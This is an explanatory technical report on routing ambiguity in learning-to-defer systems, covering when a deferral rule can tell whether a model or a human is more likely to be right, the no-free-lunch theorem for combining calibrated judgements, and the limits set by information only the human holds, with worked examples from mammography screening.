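# Routing ambiguity in human-AI collaboration: when a deferral rule cannot tell whether the model or the human is more capable

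## What does a deferral rule have to judge, and when is that judgement ambiguous?

Some decision systems split cases between a machine-learning model and a person. On many online platforms, for example, a model removes posts that plainly break the rules and passes the doubtful ones to human moderators. Handing a case to the person is called *deferral*, and the part of the system that chooses who answers is the *rejector*, also known as the deferral rule or router. *Learning to defer* means training a rejector, often together with the model, on data that include both the true answers and the human's answers. Before the person sees a case, the rejector has to judge whether the model or the person is more likely to be right. This report uses *routing ambiguity* for the condition in which the rejector cannot make this judgement reliably, since the literature has no settled name for it.

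*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such hybrid systems, calls the three parts the machine, the human and the orchestrator. It distinguishes this arrangement from human oversight, where a person checks every answer the model gives and can overrule it. Under deferral only one party answers each case, so nobody is in a position to catch a case that went to the wrong one.

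*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a Dutch experiment on 41,469 past breast screening exams. For each mammogram, software estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability was. When the software was certain, its decision to recall the woman or declare the exam normal was final. Two radiologists read the remaining exams, as is standard Dutch practice. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half. The software was certain in 38% of exams, and the rates of cancer detection (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000) and recall (23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000) were nearly the same as with ordinary double reading.

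The model here is the software, the human is a pair of radiologists, and the rejector is a threshold on the software's uncertainty. The rejector does not estimate how well the radiologists would do on a given exam. Even on the exams where the software's uncertainty was low enough that they were not deferred, it caught 85.4% of cancers, slightly fewer than the 88.9% caught by the radiologists' double reading.

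### From rejecting to deferring

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an early rule of this type, which is the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c. If the system's answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is below c. With c at 0.2, it answers whenever it is more than 80% sure. The rule relies on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that classified remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

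In Chow's setting, the decision to refuse a case does not depend on what happens to it afterwards. That is reasonable if refused cases go to someone equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that in real systems someone eventually decides every case, and that person is worse at some cases than others. Their example is a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising non-pigmented melanomas and has learned to pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should have answered despite its low confidence.

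They named the alternative "learning to defer" and proved how it relates to the older problem of rejection. The two training objectives differ in one term. For each case passed on, rejection adds a constant loss, while deferral adds the human's loss on that case. The objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every case, so rejection based on the model's confidence is a special case of deferral.

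*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the optimal deferral rule for classification with any number of classes. It also gives a surrogate loss (a smooth training objective used in place of the error count) whose ideal solution matches that rule.

### The optimal rule and the competence gap

Let x stand for everything the rejector can see when it routes a case, such as the image and the patient's age. Write m(x) for the probability that the model is right on x, and h(x) for the probability that the human is right. If the rejector keeps the case with the model, the system errs with probability 1 − m(x). If it defers, the system errs with probability 1 − h(x). The overall error rate is the average of these over all inputs, and the rejector can choose separately for each one, so picking the smaller number every time gives the smallest average.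 The optimal rule is:

defer when h(x) > m(x)

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) derives an extension to several experts, in which the rule finds the expert most likely to be right on x and then compares that expert with the model.

Human time also has a price. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the version with a cost. Their setting was a cheap model that can call on an expensive one, but the mathematics is the same with a person in the expensive model's place. If each deferral costs c, the rule becomes:

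defer when h(x) − m(x) > c

The cost c is measured in errors, so at c = 0.05, twenty deferrals are worth making only if they prevent more than one mistake. Capping the share of cases that humans can take leads to the same kind of rule, because under mild conditions every cap corresponds to some value of c. Mozannar and Sontag also let the cost vary by case, which suits work where some cases take much longer than others.

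The quantity on the left, h(x) − m(x), is the *competence gap*, written g(x). It is positive where the human is better and negative where the model is better. A rejector needs only the sign of the gap or, with a cost, whether the gap is above or below c. It does not need the exact value of either probability.

Which party is more likely to be "right" can depend on how errors are weighed. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for breast imaging, reports that AI generally has higher sensitivity than radiologists in mammography (it catches more of the cancers) and slightly lower specificity (it clears fewer of the healthy women). Which of them is more competent on a borderline image therefore depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. The theory accounts for this by replacing the chance of error with expected loss, but someone has to set the losses first.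 The comparison also depends on the radiologist who reads the image, since the same recommendations cite one system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets.

### A worked example

Suppose the cases fall into three regions, which the rejector can tell apart.

| Region | Share of cases | Model right | Human right | Competence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 90% | −5 points |
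| B | 25% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| C | 15% | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

The model's overall accuracy is 0.60 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 60 = 86%. The human's is 0.60 × 90 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 80, also 86%. Someone who knew only these two averages would have no reason to prefer either one for any case, and assigning cases by coin toss would again score 86%. Keeping A with the model and sending C to the human scores 89%, whoever takes B.

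Those three points are an example of *complementarity*, where the combined system is more accurate than either party alone. Routing can produce it only if the gap changes sign, so that the model is better on some cases and the human on others. If the model were better everywhere, the best rejector would never defer, and the system would be only as accurate as the model. The rejector is therefore useful only if it can identify cases where the human is better.

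A confidence-only rule does well here. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy in each region, a threshold at 70% defers only C, which is optimal. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that such a rule works if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the model's advantage over the human. The two orders always match if the human's accuracy is constant. But if the human is right on only 50% of C, the threshold still defers C because the model hasn't changed, and the system scores 84.5%, worse than the model's 86% on its own, as in the melanoma example.

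### What misrouting costs

*Misrouting* means sending a case to the party less likely to be right on it. Its cost follows from the optimal rule in a few lines. Let r(x) be 1 when the rejector defers and 0 when it does not. The system's accuracy is the average over all inputs of

m(x) + r(x) · g(x)

because deferring swaps the model's chance of being right for the human's. Write r\*(x) for the optimal choice. The accuracy lost by using r in place of r\* is the average of

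[r\*(x) − r(x)] · g(x)

Where the two rules agree, the bracket is zero and so is the loss. If the rejector kept a case that it should have deferred, the bracket is 1 and the gap is positive, so the loss is g(x). If it deferred a case that it should have kept, the bracket is −1 and the gap is negative, and the loss is again the size of the gap. Hence:

misrouting loss = average of |g(x)|, counting only misrouted inputs

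This equals the share of cases misrouted multiplied by the mean size of the gap among them. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) proves this for general losses, with the cost of deferral subtracted from the gap. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave an equivalent formula three years earlier.

The number of wrong routing decisions is a poor measure of the loss they cause. In the example, sending all of B to either party loses nothing, although B contains a quarter of all cases. Misrouting half of C affects 7.5% of cases and loses 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 points, which is half the possible gain from routing. Misrouting half of A also loses 1.5 points, but involves four times as many mistakes.

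The fair yardstick for a rejector is the *best visible rule*, the most accurate rejector possible with the information available at routing time. In this example that rule scores 89%, so even perfect routing leaves 11% of cases wrong. A *hindsight oracle*, which counts a case as correct whenever either party got it right, would score 97.5% if the two parties erred independently within each region. No usable rule can reach that figure, because computing it requires the true answer.

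A model and a human can also pool what they know without routing. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which a model has the patient's vital signs and a doctor takes an oral history. A predictor given both is always right, but even the best routing is not, because it always discards one party's information.

### What a score must get right

Rejectors use scores, and a score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a model's confidence as calibrated when predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. *Discrimination* is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

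In the example, a score of 86% on every case is perfectly calibrated, because the model is right on 86% of cases, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it does not distinguish C from A. Scores of 95%, 80% and 60% by region are also perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC is about 0.76. Calibration is thus always relative to some grouping of cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rejector compares an estimate of the human's accuracy with the model's confidence, that estimate must be calibrated on groups fine enough to separate the cases where the human is better from the rest.

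Published accuracy figures seldom show whether the model or the human is better on a given case. In the Dutch screening study, the software's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where it was certain and 0.87 on the others. Those figures measure how well it separated cancers from healthy exams, but don't compare it with the radiologist on the same image. Accuracy figures also transfer poorly to new settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published from 2015 to 2025, reports a pooled AUROC of about 0.89 for such software, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.73 to 0.96, and warns against applying the pooled figure to a new screening programme without local validation.

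### Three kinds of ambiguity

A rejector's estimate of the competence gap can be close to zero, or change sign with each retraining, for three reasons that call for different responses.

**Near ties.** The model and the human may be about equally good, as in region B, so the rejector cannot tell which is better. Under the loss formula, a wrong choice adds no more expected error than the gap between them. If that gap is below one point in every misrouted case, the whole system loses less than one point of accuracy. But near ties stop being ties once human time is counted. With c at 0.05, each case in B that goes to the human wastes effort equivalent to 0.05 of an error, so the model is the right choice.

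**Differences that depend on private information.** The human may use facts that neither the model nor the rejector receives. Suppose that in half of region B the radiologist knows something from the patient's history and is always right, while in the other half she is right 60% of the time. The model is right 80% of the time in both halves. Her average is also 80%, so the rejector cannot distinguish B from the harmless tie above. But she is 20 points more accurate than the model in one half and 20 points less accurate in the other, and a rule that used the history would raise the whole system's accuracy from 89% to 91.5%. No rule based only on the visible inputs can gain those 2.5 points, however much data it learns from. In general, according to Nalisnick and colleagues, the shortfall disappears only if, for each visible input, the hidden facts never change whether the human or the model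 is more accurate.

If the model were the best possible predictor from x, a human who saw only x could never beat it. Deferring could then improve accuracy only if the human had private information, which is not available to the rejector. Actual models fall short of that ideal, so humans can also beat them using x alone.

**Differences that are visible but unlearned.** In region C, the inputs identify the cases where the human is better, and the best visible rule would defer them. A particular rejector may still fail to defer them because it had too few examples of the human's decisions there, or because its training distorted the estimate. This misrouting worsens the system's decisions, but it may be correctable. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, correcting it gets harder as the human becomes more expert, because the rejector has to learn a finer pattern of strengths. A rejector that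 learned the full pattern might have absorbed so much of the human's knowledge that the system no longer needed the human.

Whether a difference is hidden from the rejector or just unlearned depends on which inputs the designers give it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the human's accuracy vary over the working day, so the optimal rule compares the model's accuracy with the human's at that hour. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the human's accuracy in region B dropped by the same 11 points, the tie would become a clear advantage for the model, and a rejector that kept deferring all of B would lose about 2.75 points while the drop lasted. A rejector that receives the time of day, or the human's recent results, can learn to adjust for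 this. Without either, it has only the images, which are the same at eight o'clock and at eleven, so more training data of the same kind will not help.

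## Can the confidence of the model and the human settle who should decide?

If a rejector cannot estimate the competence gap from the case itself, it could use the model's and the human's confidence instead. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, such as whether a lesion is malignant, and each party gives a probability that the answer is yes. A party answers yes if its probability is above 0.5, and its confidence is higher the further that probability is from 0.5. The obvious rule is to follow whichever party is more confident. If the model gives 0.9 and the human gives 0.4, the system answers yes.

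This set-up gives the rule more information than it usually has. In ordinary deferral, the human has not yet looked at the case when the rejector routes it, so the rejector has at best the model's confidence and an estimate of the human's. People are also usually bad at stating calibrated probabilities, as Nalisnick and colleagues note. But even if both numbers are available and both parties are perfectly calibrated, so that when either gives 0.8 the answer is yes in 80% of those cases, the rule can do worse than either party alone.

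### A hundred cases

| Cases | Model's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | all no |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | all no |
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | all yes |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15 yes, 25 no |

The model gives a 0.8 probability of yes in 50 cases, of which 40 are yes, and 0.3 in the other 50, of which 15 are yes, so it is calibrated. It answers yes in the first 50 and gets 40 right, then answers no in the rest and gets 35 right, for a total of 75. The human's figures are identical.

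The model and the human disagree in 20 cases. Since 0.8 is further from 0.5 than 0.3 is, the rule answers "yes" in all 20 and is wrong every time. Its score is 40 + 25 = 65. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.55 in each disputed case, which is still a "yes", so averaging also scores 65. Someone who knew that the right answer in every disputed case is "no" would score 85, the most any routing could achieve, because both parties are wrong in the remaining 15 cases.

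Calibration allows this because it only requires the model to be right in 80% of the 50 cases where it gives 0.8. The model is right in all 40 where the human agrees and in none of the 10 where the human disagrees, so once the human's score is known, 0.8 is no longer the probability that the model is right.

Suppose every score stays the same but the true answers change. All 20 disputed cases are now yes, as are 30 of the 40 cases where both parties give 0.8 and 5 of the 40 where both give 0.3. Each party is still calibrated and still gets 75 cases right, but following the more confident party now gets 85 right, and treating every disagreement as a "no" gets 65. Neither party's own record, however long, can distinguish this situation from the first one. Only cases with both parties' scores and the true answer can show who tends to be right when the two disagree.

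### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that the weakness is general. Their theorem covers two or more calibrated parties and any *collaboration strategy*, meaning a fixed function that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. Examples include averaging, majority voting, following the more confident party, and the threshold rule that uses the model's answer when its score is extreme enough and the human's otherwise.

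A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible population of cases on which the parties are calibrated. This is a low bar, since complementarity means beating the most accurate party. A strategy is *non-collaborative* if there is one party whose answer it always adopts, so long as nobody gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If that party gives exactly 0.5, the strategy may answer either way, but it must always answer the same way.) The theorem is then one line:

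every reliable strategy is non-collaborative

A strategy that sometimes follows the model and sometimes the human, based only on their probabilities, will therefore perform worse than both of them in some population.

The proof builds such a population. If a strategy does not always follow the same party, then for each party there is some combination of scores at which the strategy overrules it. Around each of these combinations, Peng and colleagues construct a batch of cases in which overruling that party was a mistake, and then they join the batches. Take the rule of following the more confident party. When the model gives 0.8 and the human 0.3, the rule answers yes and overrules the human. The construction produces this batch of 38 cases:

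| Cases | Model's probability of yes | Human's probability of yes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | all no |
| 28 | 0.8 | 1 | all yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | all yes |

The group sizes come from the odds that correspond to each score. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the cases where the model gives 0.8 consist of 28 yes cases and 7 no cases. A probability of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, so the cases where the human gives 0.3 consist of 3 yes cases and the same 7 no cases. Both the model and the human are calibrated.

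The rule gets the seven "no" cases wrong and the rest right, for a score of 31. The model makes the same seven mistakes and also scores 31. The human, whom the rule overruled, is wrong only on the three cases in the last row and scores 35.

In a second batch with the roles swapped, the model gets 35 cases right, and the human and the rule get 31 each. Across all 76 cases, the model and the human each get 66 right and the rule gets 62. Both the model and the human remain calibrated, because each score matches the true rate in both batches. The same construction works for any other strategy, starting from the scores at which it overrules each party.

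### Overriding only when certain

The theorem makes an exception for probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. When a calibrated party gives a probability of 1, the answer is always yes, whatever the other party thinks. A system can therefore let one party decide by default and let the other override it only when certain, and it will never be less accurate than the default party. Peng and colleagues suggest this as a working arrangement, with either the human or the algorithm in charge and the other correcting obvious mistakes.

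That guarantee does not hold when the human is only nearly certain. Of 100 cases to which a calibrated human gives a 0.95 probability of yes, five are no. If those five are exactly the cases where the model predicts no, every override that changes the model's answer is wrong.

The possible damage is limited, however. Suppose the human overrides the model only when she is at least 95% sure, and that this happens in a fifth of all cases. She is wrong in at most 5% of that fifth, so her overrides can lower accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with leaving every case to the model. A strict threshold keeps most of the protection, provided that the confidence scores are still calibrated at the extremes. This is hard to verify, because a party that was wrong in 1% of the cases it called certain would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 300 of them right in a row.

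### Independent errors

Peng and colleagues compared their setting with methods that do combine judgements successfully, and found that those methods rely on either independence between the parties or data on how the parties behave jointly. The classic example of relying on independence is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror.

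If the model's and the human's scores were independent once the true answer was fixed, each party's separate record would be enough to work out what a disagreement means. In the hundred-case example, 58% of the disputed cases would then be yes, and following the more confident party would score about 78. But the two would also disagree in about 37 cases instead of the actual 20, so the scores alone are enough to rule out independence here.

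In practice, nobody can guarantee that a model's and a human's judgments are independent. The model and the human often work from the same scan, and a blurred scan is hard for both. Wrongly assuming independence means counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time, and a radiologist and a model each put the probability of yes at 80% because of the same shadow. The right probability is still 80%, but treating the two judgments as independent multiplies their 4 to 1 odds together, giving 16 to 1, or about 94%.

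*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who double counts the evidence they share with an AI when combining its advice with their own knowledge. When the overlap in evidence is small, the advice still helps. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse than no advice would, and only a sufficiently capable AI makes up for the double counting. At high overlap, it is always best for either the human or the AI to decide alone.

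### Learning how the errors fall together

Instead of assuming independence, one can record both parties' answers and the true outcome on the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) defines *opportunity* as the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the human is right, and *risk* as the share where the AI is right and the human is wrong. A routing system's accuracy is then the AI's own accuracy, plus the part of the opportunity it sends to the human, minus the part of the risk it sends to the human.

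In the hundred-case example, opportunity and risk are 10% each. Following the more confident party sends the human all the risk and none of the opportunity, so accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. The best rule does the reverse and reaches 85%.

The model and the human are both wrong in 15 of the 100 cases. Independent errors would coincide in about six, so the errors are positively correlated. With each party's accuracy fixed, this correlation limits how much routing can gain, because each additional shared error removes one case that routing could have gotten right. The correlation does not determine which rule will achieve the gain, because the confidence rule works perfectly in the altered version of the example, which also has 15 shared errors.

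Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, derive the general condition. They divide cases into types and let each party have its own average loss on each type. The combined system puts a weight w between 0 and 1 on the human, which may differ by type; deferral is the special case where w is always 0 or 1. As with routing, complementarity requires each party to be better on some types, and it also requires w to vary between types. Let A and H be the overall losses of the algorithm and the human, with A no larger than H, and let a and h be their losses on a given type. The system beats both parties exactly when

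(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w with (a − A) − (h − H)

To beat the algorithm alone, the combination must give the human more weight where the algorithm does unusually badly compared with the human, and by enough to make up for the human's worse average. In one of their examples, doctors grading disease severity have an average loss of 0.75 and the algorithm 0.5. If the doctors rely on themselves mostly where the algorithm is better, the combined loss is 0.79, worse than either. If each party instead gets three-quarters of the weight where it is better, the combined loss is 0.53, still slightly worse than the algorithm alone. The same weights give a combined loss of 0.45 when the two parties' losses vary more between the two types of case.

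Donahue and colleagues also show that complementarity is possible even when both parties find the same cases difficult. In another example, the doctors' loss is 1.48 on one type of record and 0.02 on the other, while the algorithm's is 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on the first type, yet the combined loss is again 0.45 because the doctors are far better than the algorithm on the second.

Confidence scores become useful when there is joint data on the human and the model. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five types of neural network sorted 4,800 distorted images into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model used images with known labels to learn how the two parties' scores varied together, then combined their judgements on new images. Combining only their answers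 gave 63.6% accuracy on the most distorted images. Adding both parties' confidence raised this to 72.2%, and also correcting for the mistakes each party tended to make in each category raised it to 74.8%.

The same study estimated the correlation between a human's and a network's scores at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. A human paired with a network could therefore outperform both a pair of humans and a pair of networks, but only if the human and the network were about equally accurate. According to Steyvers and colleagues' theory, their accuracies could differ more if their scores were uncorrelated, but still only up to a limit. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models and again estimates the correlation from data.

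These methods use both the model's and the human's answers on every case, which takes more human time than deferral. For a rejector, a confidence of 0.8 from the model does not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the human, so it takes data on both to establish who should decide at each combination of scores.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that every strategy that truly combines the model and the human fails on some population, but it doesn't show how often such populations occur or how large the loss is. They need not be typical. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy in its setting automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to humans.

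The theorem also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. Peng and colleagues show that if performance instead means squared error (the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0), averaging the parties' probabilities is always reliable. In the hundred-case example, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 0.185 for each party to 0.1725. Yet rounding the averages to yes or no lowers accuracy by ten points. When the answer is no, an average of 0.55 is moderately wrong, but rounding it to yes makes it entirely wrong. A clinic has to round because it must either recall a patient or send her home.

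The theorem does not obviously hold with three or more possible answers, and Peng and colleagues leave that case open. Their proof uses the fact that when two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. It also assumes a strategy without randomness. Tossing a coin to choose which party to follow gives an average accuracy midway between the two, so it never does worse than the worse party or better than the better one.

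Finally, the theorem covers only strategies that use the stated probabilities alone. It does not cover a rejector that also receives the image and has learned from past outcomes where each party does well, or a threshold that designers chose using outcomes from the population they serve, as in the Dutch screening study. The evidence for such a rule comes from those outcomes, and it extends only to populations where the two parties err together in much the same way.

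### Guarantees from partial knowledge

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) examines what a decision-maker can guarantee when the quality of each source is known but not how the sources are related. In its example, Covid and flu are equally likely, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. Coughing occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever in 50% and 10%. Treating everyone who coughs yields 8.5 on average, and treating everyone with a fever yields 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee an average above 8.5.

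They prove that whenever there are two possible states of the world and two actions, the best guarantee comes from using the best single source and ignoring the others. This is true whether the sources pass on their raw evidence or only their probabilities. Peng and colleagues' theorem allows a system to always follow one party, and this result identifies which one, if the system knows how accurate each party is.

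When there are more than two actions, combining sources can improve the guarantee. The decision-maker ranks the actions from most cautious to most aggressive and, for each neighbouring pair, uses the source best at choosing between them. By that logic, a clinic choosing between discharge, a repeat scan and a biopsy could rely on the model to decide whether discharge is safe and on the radiologist to decide whether a biopsy is warranted.

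Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker with different partial knowledge, who knows how good the human is and how the AI's predictions vary with the human's, but is unsure how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. This situation is common because collecting many predictions from a model is easier than waiting for outcomes. For numerical predictions judged by squared error, they prove that some rule is guaranteed to beat the human alone if the AI's predictions are positively related to the truth, by at least a minimum amount, and its errors are not positively correlated with the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if the AI is informative enough, and the human imprecise enough, to outweigh the correlation.

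Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments. They also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like the human's, such as telling it to correct for likely human mistakes or to reason against the obvious view. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments made the correlation negative, at −0.34. In that case, the combined human and AI forecast had a mean squared error of 0.0049, against 0.0052 for the best forecast based on the human's predictions alone.

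## What if the human knows something the rule cannot see?

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient can talk to the patient, while a risk score uses only the fields in the record. Such private information is often the reason to involve a human, because without it she could not beat a model that used the visible inputs perfectly. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the theory of learning to defer assumes a human with private information. But that information also makes the rejector's job harder, because the rejector must identify when to defer without access to it, which Mozannar and Sontag call the "hard task."

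### Evidence that experts know more than the record

An expert can know something useful and still predict badly, so comparing accuracy does not show who has private information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't rely on that comparison. It pairs cases whose recorded inputs are identical or nearly so, then randomly swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair, many times. If the expert used only the recorded inputs, the swaps should make no difference on average. If the real predictions fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was using other information.

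One study tested whether physicians' decisions to admit or discharge emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding contained information missing from the nine recorded inputs to a standard risk score. The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that their decisions did contain such information.

It is much harder to identify which patients this information helps, as a rejector must. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of these patients into groups with identical inputs. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show where a physician's opinion was worth having. They then grouped patients more loosely, putting together those whom no simple decision tree could usefully tell apart. This produced seven groups, and the physicians'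 decisions still added information to what the trees could predict.

Information can be private to the human because designers left it out of the model's inputs. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) analysed a task in which people looked at a photo of a group and guessed whether it had solved an escape-room puzzle. The algorithms received only 33 features of each photo, such as the number of people and their ages. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time and the best model 72.2%. Yet among photos to which the model gave similar scores, people's guesses still helped to predict the outcome.

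Humans can also beat real models when both have the same information. In the same paper, three radiologists and eight leading algorithms looked for collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, and neither group was clearly better overall. But every algorithm reported a collapse on 148 of the images, and among those patients, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the ones who did not have a collapse.

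Alur and colleagues count this as a win for the radiologists because they measured the correlation between answers and truth, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. The radiologists do less well if we compare the number of errors. The published rates are consistent with 106 patients who had the condition and 42 who did not, so the algorithms got 106 images right, two of the radiologists got 107 each, and the third got 97. Deferring these images to the radiologists would have gained almost nothing unless a false alarm was clearly worse than a missed case.

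### How finely a rejector must sort cases

Suppose first that the human knows nothing the rule cannot see. Nalisnick and colleagues describe what a rejector needs in terms of a *partition*, which assigns every input to exactly one group. A partition can be as coarse as one group for all inputs or as fine as one group per distinct input. The rejector's estimate of the human's accuracy is calibrated on a partition if, for every input, it equals the share of cases the human gets right in that input's group.

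The rejector defers when this estimate is higher than the model's confidence. Their main theorem on delegation assumes that the model and the human are never exactly tied, and that the partition also separates inputs on which the model's output differs. The rejector then makes the fewest possible errors exactly when:

no group mixes inputs where the human is better with inputs where the model is better

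This follows because the estimate and the model's confidence are both constant within a group, so the rejector makes the same choice for every case in it. If the human is better on all of the cases, her average accuracy is above the model's confidence, and the rejector correctly defers. If the model is better on all of them, the rejector correctly leaves them to the model. In a mixed group, either choice is wrong for some cases, and the loss on each of those cases equals the competence gap.

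In the earlier example with three regions, the model and the human both average exactly 88% across regions A and C. A rejector that groups these two regions together is perfectly calibrated and rates the model and the human as equal, even though the human is 20 points better in C.

Giving the rejector the model's confidence as an input would separate these two regions, because the model's confidence is 95% in A and 60% in C. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend this for every deferral system. Madras and colleagues did it in 2018, but most later systems estimate the human's accuracy from the case alone.

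The theorem specifies what the rejector must achieve but not how to learn such a rejector. It also assumes perfect calibration, which is hard to verify even on moderately fine partitions. The paper's experiments cover only systems that combine answers.

### The error that more training cannot remove

Suppose the human also uses a hidden fact. The rejector has only the visible input, so it can at best compare the model's accuracy with the human's average accuracy over everything that might be hidden behind that input. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their theorem still holds when this average replaces the human's actual accuracy. A rejector that meets the condition is the best rule that uses only the visible input, but it may do worse than a rule that also used the hidden fact.

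For example, the model might be right 75% of the time on cases with the same visible input, such as patients with identical records. A hidden fact is present in half of these cases. The human is right 95% of the time when it is present and 45% when it is absent, for an average of 70%.

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always defer | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70% |
| Never defer | 75% |
| Defer only when the hidden fact is present | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85% |

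The best visible rule never defers, because the human's 70% accuracy is below the model's 75%. The ten-point gap between this rule and the last one is an *irreducible routing error*. More training data would only make the rejector's estimates of the two accuracies more precise, which would further support never deferring.

The error disappears if the hidden fact never changes who is better. If she were right 95% of the time with the fact and 80% without it, the rejector would always defer and lose no accuracy. If the second figure were 65%, it would still always defer, and accuracy would be 80%. A rule that could use the fact would reach 85%, so the error would be five percentage points.

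Nalisnick and colleagues compare the human with the model's stated confidence. That confidence cannot vary with a fact the model never receives, but the model's accuracy can. A hidden fact often helps the human because it changes the right answer, and the model will tend to be wrong in those cases. If the model were right 55% of the time when the fact was present and 95% when it was absent, it would still average 75%. A rule with access to the fact would score 95%, and the irreducible error would be 20 points instead of 10.

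Unrecorded facts can also distort what a model learns from past treatments. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail but did not record frailty, a model trained on their records may wrongly predict that the drug does harm. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) addresses this problem by deferring some cases to people who can find out the unrecorded facts. Under its assumptions, the combined policy is guaranteed to improve on both the existing human policy and one based only on the records.

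Sometimes a system can pay for a missing fact, for instance by ordering a test. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a rule that chooses an expert and which extra source of information to buy for that expert. The rule makes both choices from the original input, before anyone has read the source. The extra information can therefore improve the expert's answer, but it can't inform the choice of expert.

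Extra information does not always help the person who receives it. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that shows people supporting information only when it is likely to reduce their errors. On benchmark datasets, the rule worked better than always or never showing the information.

### Could a good enough rejector replace the human?

To follow a very expert human, the rejector's partition must come close to the way she distinguishes cases, at least near the boundary between deferring and not deferring. This creates the paradox mentioned earlier, that such a rejector might make her unnecessary. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but do not prove it.

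Knowing who will be right is different from knowing the answer. A hospital manager can learn that one radiologist is excellent with dense breast tissue without being able to read a mammogram. Similarly, the theorem requires only knowing whether the human is better on each input, while replacing the human would require knowing her answers.

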